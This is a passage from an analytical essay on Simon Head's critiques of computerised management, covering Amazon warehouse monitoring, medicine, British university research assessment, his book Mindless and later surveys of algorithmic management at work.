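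The evidence from medicine is better, partly because Head went back to doctors he had first interviewed ten years earlier. In 2000 the largest managed care companies announced that they would stop deciding in advance which treatments to pay for. The doctors told Head that the same case managers now interfered afterwards, by disputing whether a scan had met their guidelines and then cutting the payment. Practices had to employ full-time assistants to argue with them. Low fees also forced doctors to hurry. Head's source on this, the medical historian Kenneth Ludmerer, gave both the number of patients a day that many companies required and a far higher number that some doctors reported. The two numbers largely explain why reviewers of *The New Ruthless Economy* had disagreed about the figure.

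Head admired some software, and the essay gives two examples. Xerox had given its repair technicians an automated list of faults and remedies, but the machines kept breaking down in ways the list did not cover. Researchers at the company then built Eureka, a database to which technicians added their own solutions once a committee of colleagues had checked them. In three years it collected 30,000 cases and saved an estimated $100 million. In Indianapolis, doctors and technologists at the Regenstrief Institute built a system that held the records of more than three million patients. It warned physicians about dangerous drug combinations and repeated tests, but the physicians made the final decision. In both cases the people who did the work had helped to shape the system and still used their own judgement.

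These examples strengthen his case against the harsher systems because they are evidence that companies had an alternative. Head also cited McKinsey's finding that productivity growth in banking and health care had slowed slightly in the late 1990s, and took it as a sign that industrial methods suited those services badly. He did not reconcile this with his claim, near the end, that managers liked the methods because they raised productivity without raising skills or pay. That claim may be true of Wal-Mart, but his own evidence contradicts it in banking and health care, where managers perhaps wanted control or lower costs.

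Two of the books under review dealt with the effects on workers. In *The Culture of the New Capitalism*, Sennett argued that constant reorganisation destroyed loyalty and made experience worthless. For *Bait and Switch*, Ehrenreich posed for ten months as an unemployed public relations manager and found only commission work selling insurance or cosmetics. Career coaches gave her personality tests but never tried to find out whether she could do the job. Head inferred that companies wanted cheerful, obedient employees more than able ones. His reading is plausible, but the coaches were selling their services to job-seekers, so their tests are only indirect evidence of what employers wanted.

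Head ended with the Democrats then running for president. He thought Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama and John Edwards all deplored inequality without blaming corporate power, and he pointed out that Edwards had earned $479,512 from a hedge fund in 2006. The blog post *Can Anyone do Anything about the Pathology of Today's Workplace?* (2007) says that none of the three books was particularly new and that Head looked to the future only at the end.

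### Targets for scholars

Head's Oxford connections are most visible in "The Threat to British Universities", in the January 13, 2011, issue of The New York Review of Books. He wrote about a system of state control that he believed was ruining British scholarship, and he traced it to American business schools. He drew on a friend in a humanities department at Oxford and a bookseller at Blackwell's, an Oxford bookshop.

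Head mainly blamed the Balanced Scorecard, which Robert Kaplan of Harvard Business School and the consultant David Norton introduced in 1992. Companies had traditionally judged themselves by financial results. Kaplan and Norton proposed that, with networked computers, managers could also set numerical targets, or "key performance indicators", for customer relations, internal processes, and innovation and learning. Head argued that consulting firms brought this thinking to the British government, which applied it to universities. Academics now had to worry about research grants, student numbers, prizes and "units of assessment".

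This control worked through research funding. Every six or seven years the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), the state body that distributed research funds, held a Research Assessment Exercise. Each academic whom a department entered submitted four pieces of work. In 2008 departments entered 52,409 academics, and 67 panels of specialists graded more than 200,000 items from one star to four. HEFCE then gave less money to departments with lower grades. Departments knew beforehand that the penalty would be severe but not how large it would be, so they appointed senior colleagues as "line managers" to chase the others. Head's friend was struggling to finish the book of a lifetime before the 2007 deadline, and about $120,000 of his department's funding was thought to depend on it.

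Head's most useful source was Richard Baggaley, European publishing director of Princeton University Press. Baggaley had complained in 2007 that the exercise favoured journal articles and cautious, specialised monographs, which scholars could finish in time, over ambitious books that might redefine a subject. As a publisher he had an interest in such books, but he also saw a great deal of British academic writing. A young historian told Head that his line manager asked about citations and the journal's standing before asking whether an article was any good.

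All this is good evidence that the assessments distorted research, but much weaker evidence that the Balanced Scorecard was responsible. Britain held its first national assessment of university research in 1986, six years before Kaplan and Norton published their first article on the scorecard, and Head himself dated the system to the late 1980s. The scorecard may have added to the targets and supplied some of the vocabulary. Head's opening pages on Margaret Thatcher are more persuasive about the system's origins. She distrusted academics who lived on public money, and Oxford refused her an honorary degree in 1985 by 738 votes to 319. Both parties then kept tightening financial control.

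In the United States, where no single body controlled research funding and tenured professors could resist, Head found that the pressure fell on teaching instead. Texas A&M University drew up a profit and loss account for each member of staff, setting salary and benefits against the income from students taught. It showed a loss of $26,863 for Chester Dunning, a respected historian of Russia, because it did not count research. On another campus an untenured teacher, Stephanie Juarez, was about four times as profitable as a tenure-track colleague, mainly because she cost half as much. (Head gave her profit as $86,411, but his figures for her income and cost leave about $70,500.) He thought such calculations explained why the number of full-time academics without tenure had grown by 223 percent between 1976 and 2005, while the tenured and tenure-track faculty grew by 17 percent. He compared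 the result to the labour economics of Wal-Mart and call centres, and returned to the subject of universities in *Mindless*.

The replies found by an ordinary web search all support Head's argument. *Managerialism and the University* (2011), a British blog post, extends it to philosophy, where the hope of outside money was already drawing departments towards business ethics and other applied subjects. It also blames the universities, because the older and newer ones had lobbied separately and left the government free to do as it liked. TFW saw a warning for Australia, which was introducing a similar assessment, and quoted a reader who called its journal rankings "cheap surrogates for actually reading" the papers. Sauvons l'Université, a French campaign site, reposted the opening of Head's essay, also known as *The Grim Threat to British Universities*, and a Moscow education journal reprinted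 the essay later in 2011.

Other scholars had reached much the same view without Head's theory about Harvard. The historian Anthony Grafton (2010), in *Britain*, had already told the Review's readers that politicians and managers had brought the universities to a crisis over thirty years. In the *London Review of Books*, the Oxford historian Keith Thomas (2011), in *Universities under Attack*, complained of premature and unnecessary publication and agreed with Baggaley that social scientists were writing fewer books. But Thomas also allowed, in a passage quoted in a blog post about the article, that research assessment had at first been "a stimulus". Head did not concede this or ask whether some departments had needed a stimulus.

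## Mindless and the later writing on computers at work, 2014 onward

Basic Books published Head's second book, *Mindless: Why Smarter Machines Are Making Dumber Humans*, on 11 February 2014. In it he returned to Wal-Mart's shop floors, American medicine and British universities, which he had treated separately in his essays. He now argued that one family of software, which he called Computer Business Systems (CBSs), lay behind all three.

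*'Mindless' can be pretty depressing* (Hughey, 2014) quotes Head's thesis from near the beginning of the book. As in his first book, he argued that companies used information technology "to deskill labor, diminish its role, and so weaken its earning power", and kept the gains from higher output. He now called the gap between output and pay "the desired outcome of this regime". "Desired" adds a claim about motive, though such a gap could open without anyone planning it.

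### How the systems work

In *The Programmed Prospect Before Us*, Skidelsky (2014) summarises Head's account of the three parts of a CBS. A computer network links all employees' workstations. "Data warehouses" hold the information managers need to follow employees' actions in real time and compare them with set standards. Expert systems, programs that imitate human reasoning, do some of the thinking that a service job requires. Head traced the whole design to the armed forces, which wanted it for controlling battlefields.

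Head distinguished "process", a series of operations and the way they fit together, from "practice", the knowledge and skill that people build up by doing a job, much of which they could not write down. In a computer business system (CBS), process displaces practice. Managers see their staff as numbers, code words and shapes on a screen, and middle managers, who used to do the overseeing, come under the same monitoring.

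Head's most detailed example is Amazon, in a chapter that ZNetwork, a left-wing website, excerpted at length. Amazon's experts began by applying Frederick Taylor's method to shelving, moving and packing goods. They timed each subtask in seconds and made the fastest routine compulsory. At Rugeley in England, employees carried a satellite-navigation computer that chose their route through the warehouse, set a target time for the trip and recorded whether they met it, which managers could see at once. Anyone who fell behind got a warning by text message, and those who collected too many demerits lost their jobs.

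Amazon used people as well as software to monitor its workers. A student who packed parcels at Augsburg in Germany described six overseers whose job was to keep the packing lines moving. They reprimanded people for talking or pausing for breath, and noted who went to the bathroom and whether they used the nearest one. Head called Amazon's monitoring "the most oppressive I have ever come across".

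Managers then raised the targets. Amazon's operations chief told business students in 2009 that his staff mapped every step of a line, went back to look for waste, and drew up a faster routine. Often managers raised targets without such a study. Mark Zweifel, who unloaded and scanned boxes at Allentown, Pennsylvania, learned after six months that his target had doubled from 250 units an hour to 500. He met the new target, but saw older colleagues fail.

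A temporary worker in his fifties at the same warehouse had to pick 1,200 items in a ten-hour shift, or one every thirty seconds. Each day he walked thirteen to fifteen miles and got down on his hands and knees 250 to 300 times. Amazon reprimanded him for slowness and eventually fired him. By then only three of the hundred temporary workers who had started with him were left.

That last figure comes from one dismissed man, and it doesn't show how many of the other ninety-seven failed to keep up, since temporary workers also quit. Most of Head's evidence on Amazon comes second-hand from reporters at the *Financial Times*, the Allentown *Morning Call* and German news organisations. But their witnesses worked in different warehouses in three countries and described much the same regime, so there is little reason to doubt the targets or the monitoring.

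### Doctors, callers and borrowers

As in his earlier writing, Head thought such software worked worst in jobs that involve dealing with people, as in health care, education, customer service, and hiring and firing, because no script or set of categories covers every caller or patient.

Science News, in its review of *Mindless*, retells Head's best small example. Head telephoned Microsoft about a computer problem, and the agent, who was free to improvise, made quick progress. When the trouble turned out to involve the hardware, they were joined by a Toshiba agent who had to follow a script, and progress stopped. This is only one call, and the hardware fault may have been harder to diagnose, but most people who have telephoned a help line will recognise the experience.

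Such work also harms the public. Bethune stressed this in the Maclean's review of *Mindless*, listing borrowers, patients, students and taxpayers among those who suffer. The borrowers come from Head's chapter on the 2008 financial crisis, where he argued that banks such as Goldman Sachs had automated the work of turning mortgages into securities, so that nobody in the process used the judgement that would have stopped the worst loans. This can be only a small part of the explanation, because people at the banks chose to make and sell these securities and earned a great deal from them.

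Rich customers can avoid all this through what Head called a "concierge economy", in which doctors and bankers know their clients personally and use computers to supplement their own skill. He noted that Goldman Sachs's private bank had no digital scripts. Horst Brand had guessed in his 2005 review of Head's earlier book that medicine would divide in this way. The concierge economy supports Head's argument because it suggests that people who can afford to choose prefer a service that relies on judgement.

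### The alternatives

Head blamed business culture for the harm and offered examples of companies and countries that did better. Skidelsky lists them: German codetermination, under which employees' representatives share in decisions; Norwegian and Danish workplaces where staff help design the software; the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain's Basque region; the John Lewis Partnership, an employee-owned British retailer; and Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer. In Head's account, all of them improved workers' skills and pay.

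Head used Amazon's German warehouses to compare countries under one employer. No independent body represented the company's staff in Britain or the United States, but in Germany it faced works councils and Ver.di, a services union with 2.2 million members. When Ver.di asked for talks on pay and conditions at Leipzig in December 2012, managers refused, saying employees should be thinking about their customers. After a scandal over security guards who allegedly intimidated temporary workers in their lodgings, government ministers attacked the company, and its German chief said he would welcome more works councils.

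Head thought the union had a good chance of winning. But the Augsburg warehouse with its six overseers was also in Germany, so German institutions had not yet prevented the conditions he deplored. At that stage they gave workers a better way to fight back, which is less than he wanted to show.

In the excerpt on ZNetwork, Head acknowledged that if the union succeeded, productivity would grow more slowly, customers would pay more, and next-day delivery would no longer be certain. He also conceded that the cost to customers would "far outweigh the monetary benefits to employees". Wal-Mart's defenders had said much the same about its low prices. Head answered that money was the wrong measure, and asked what a customer's inconvenience was worth compared with millions of damaged lives. This is a moral argument, and a reader who cares about poor customers as well as poor workers may not accept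 it.

Head's political remedy was a coalition of everyone losing out, from low-paid warehouse staff to middle managers and ordinary professionals. He expected the economy's failure to reward most Americans to open up public debate. Bethune found the remedy much less clear than the diagnosis. That criticism is partly fair, since Head did not explain why a middle manager would side with the people he was monitoring.

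### The reviews and the title

Most reviewers liked *Mindless*. Kirkus Reviews gave it a star and called it "sobering, important". Science News expected the conclusions to irk some readers but judged the documentation thorough.

The longest review, by Skidelsky, an economic historian and the biographer of John Maynard Keynes, appeared in the April 3, 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. Head had a long connection with the magazine and its foundation, so its choice to review him at length is weak evidence of the book's standing. Skidelsky, who published his own book called *Mindless*, on artificial intelligence, in 2024, praised Head for translating management jargon into plain language and called the book "a powerful indictment" of Anglo-American capitalism. He also made three serious criticisms.

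Skidelsky thought Head too ready to believe what engineering manuals promised. He wanted Head to question the designers, or to work undercover in a warehouse as the journalist Carole Cadwalladr had done. He also pointed out that people resist, as flight attendants at Cathay Pacific did in 2012 when they threatened to stop smiling. The criticism is fair for the offices but less so for Amazon, where Head relied on what employees had told reporters.

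Skidelsky also read the book as a lament for the 1950s and 1960s, and pointed out that in Britain the food was dreadful then and cars broke down. But most of the organisations Head used as models were still running in 2014, so his case cannot rest on nostalgia alone.

Head wanted people to be partners of machines. Skidelsky's third and most damaging criticism is that Head never faced the possibility that machines would permanently replace them. Amazon had bought Kiva, a maker of warehouse robots, in 2012. If a worker only has to follow simple rules, a machine can in principle do the same job, and the employer does not have to share the gains with it. So if Head was right about these jobs, there was good reason to expect them to disappear. Skidelsky preferred Keynes's idea of turning technological unemployment into leisure.

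Barker, in a short review titled *Mindless* on his own website, was harsher. He found the book scattered, could not see why it included a passage on the Cold War, and thought Head had confused his subject with workers' rights. The Amazon chapter partly supports that last criticism. In the summer of 2011 the Allentown warehouse had no air conditioning, the temperature reached 110 degrees Fahrenheit, and ambulances waited outside for employees with heat stroke. The conditions were shocking, but managers kept the loading doors shut for fear of theft, a decision that had little to do with software.

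Barker also denied that Head had proved people were becoming "dumber", and here he was right. To prove it, Head would have needed to test the same people before and after years of such work, or compare them with similar people in freer jobs. His evidence is about the jobs, and the Toshiba agent may have been as able as the one at Microsoft but had no permission to show it. Skills that people never use may well fade, and a beginner who only reads scripts will probably not acquire them, but these are only reasonable guesses. Head's opening statement of his thesis is about deskilling and pay, not intelligence, and the book supports it much better than it supports the subtitle.

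### "Big Brother Goes Digital"

Four years later, in "Big Brother Goes Digital" (The New York Review of Books, May 24, 2018), Head wrote about a form of monitoring that did not need a workstation. The article begins with the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild, who in 1983 described how airlines required stewardesses to display cheerfulness. The airlines' managers were not on the planes, so they relied on passengers' reports and the occasional spy. Head argued that wearable sensors now let managers monitor workers without being present.

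His main example was the sociometric badge, which Alex Pentland and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The badge hangs around the neck and records how often its wearer speaks, as well as the wearer's tone and body language. Humanyze, a company that Pentland helped to found, sold the system to businesses. Its software draws the members of a group as small circles and joins them with lines, which are thicker where the data suggest a better relationship. Pentland reported that at one business meeting in Japan, the lines from two Japanese members of an eight-person team were thin on the first day and had thickened by the seventh. Head suspected that managers had nudged them persistently in between. Another client built a robotic coffee machine that used the badge data to identify which employees should mix more, then rolled over to them.

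Volometrix, a firm that Microsoft bought in 2015, measured employees' contacts without a badge. It divided the hours an employee spent on email and meetings by the number of colleagues who counted as "network connections". A colleague counted only if their interactions with the employee were frequent enough and met a threshold for "intimacy", which required at least two interactions a month in groups of five or fewer. An employee with sixty such hours and twenty connections would score three hours per connection. Another who spent sixty hours on a difficult problem with four colleagues would score fifteen and look far less efficient. Head did not give this example, but it illustrates his general complaint that managers' software leaves out the substance of the work.

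Much of his evidence about what these products could do came from the companies selling them, one of which boasted that it could monitor "almost 100 percent of employee activity". Skidelsky's complaint about manuals applies here too. The evidence of harm is independent of the sellers, but it is indirect because it did not come from tests of badges. A study of seven companies owned by AT&T linked intense monitoring to a 27 percent increase in shoulder pain or stiffness and a 21 percent increase in back pain.

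Head mentioned artificial intelligence once in the essay, in reply to Pentland's claim that such systems were more rational and dependable than people. He wrote that their intelligence was not that of "disembodied artificial intelligence—whatever that may look like" but that of corporate managers who had ideas about how subordinates should behave. Managers tell programmers what they want, and the programmers build it into the algorithms. He was describing workplace monitoring products and made no prediction about AI in general.

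### The dispute with Brynjolfsson and McAfee

Head applied the same idea in his quarrel with Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two MIT scholars who had written *The Second Machine Age* (2014) and *Machine, Platform, Crowd* (2017). They presented digital technology as a source of great prosperity, though they admitted that some people, "even a majority", could end up worse off, especially those in relatively unskilled work. Head objected that they treated this as the natural effect of technology and left the state to help those who lost out. As in 1996, he held that managers' choices decided who gained, and that the winners were shareholders and top executives.

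He also looked at what the two books left out. He counted eighteen references to Amazon, all to its technical achievements and none to its monitoring of staff, and found no mention of trade unions. He concluded that the two men were writing as "propagandists" for a business audience. The omissions matter in books about technology and work, but the accusation goes too far, because the books acknowledge that most people might lose, which propagandists would be unlikely to do.

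Head's better argument came from Virginia Doellgast, a Cornell scholar who compared call centres in Germany and the United States. In German telecommunications, works councils had negotiated limits on the use of software to watch employees and set their pace, and many employees worked in self-managed teams without scripts. These workplaces had less stress, lower staff turnover, higher pay and better service than both American workplaces and German ones where employees had no representation. The comparison within Germany is valuable because it makes national differences in training or culture a less likely explanation. It is good evidence against the view that technology alone determines how people work. It is also a partial answer to Skidelsky, since work that looks routine under a script may need skill when there is no script.

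Recent surveys support some of Head's claims about monitoring. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre questioned 70,316 people across the EU in 2024 and 2025, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. The centre's report, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), found that 37 percent of workers have their hours monitored automatically, 14 percent work under cameras and 21 percent get tasks from an automated system, but only 2 percent face all the main kinds of monitoring and automated management. Using the same survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that physical tracking by camera, wearable sensor or GPS is associated with less autonomy and more intense work, while monitoring of computer activity has only modest or neutral links with job quality. These findings fit Head's account of warehouses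 and badges better than his account of offices, though the survey did not measure harm to patients or customers. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026) finds the damage almost entirely in central and eastern Europe and suggests that labour institutions protect workers in the west, much as Head argued, although a correlation between countries does not prove this. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90 percent of managers in the United States, where Head thought workers had least protection, said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, against 79 percent in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. Its definition is broad enough to include ordinary scheduling software, so the 90 percent figure does not describe workplaces like Amazon's.

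### Since 2018

"Big Brother Goes Digital" is the latest piece by Head that The New York Review of Books lists, and web searches find no later article, interview or public statement. All his known writing therefore predates today's generative AI, and he has no known published view of it. In November 2025 the magazine still listed his posts at New York University and at its own foundation.
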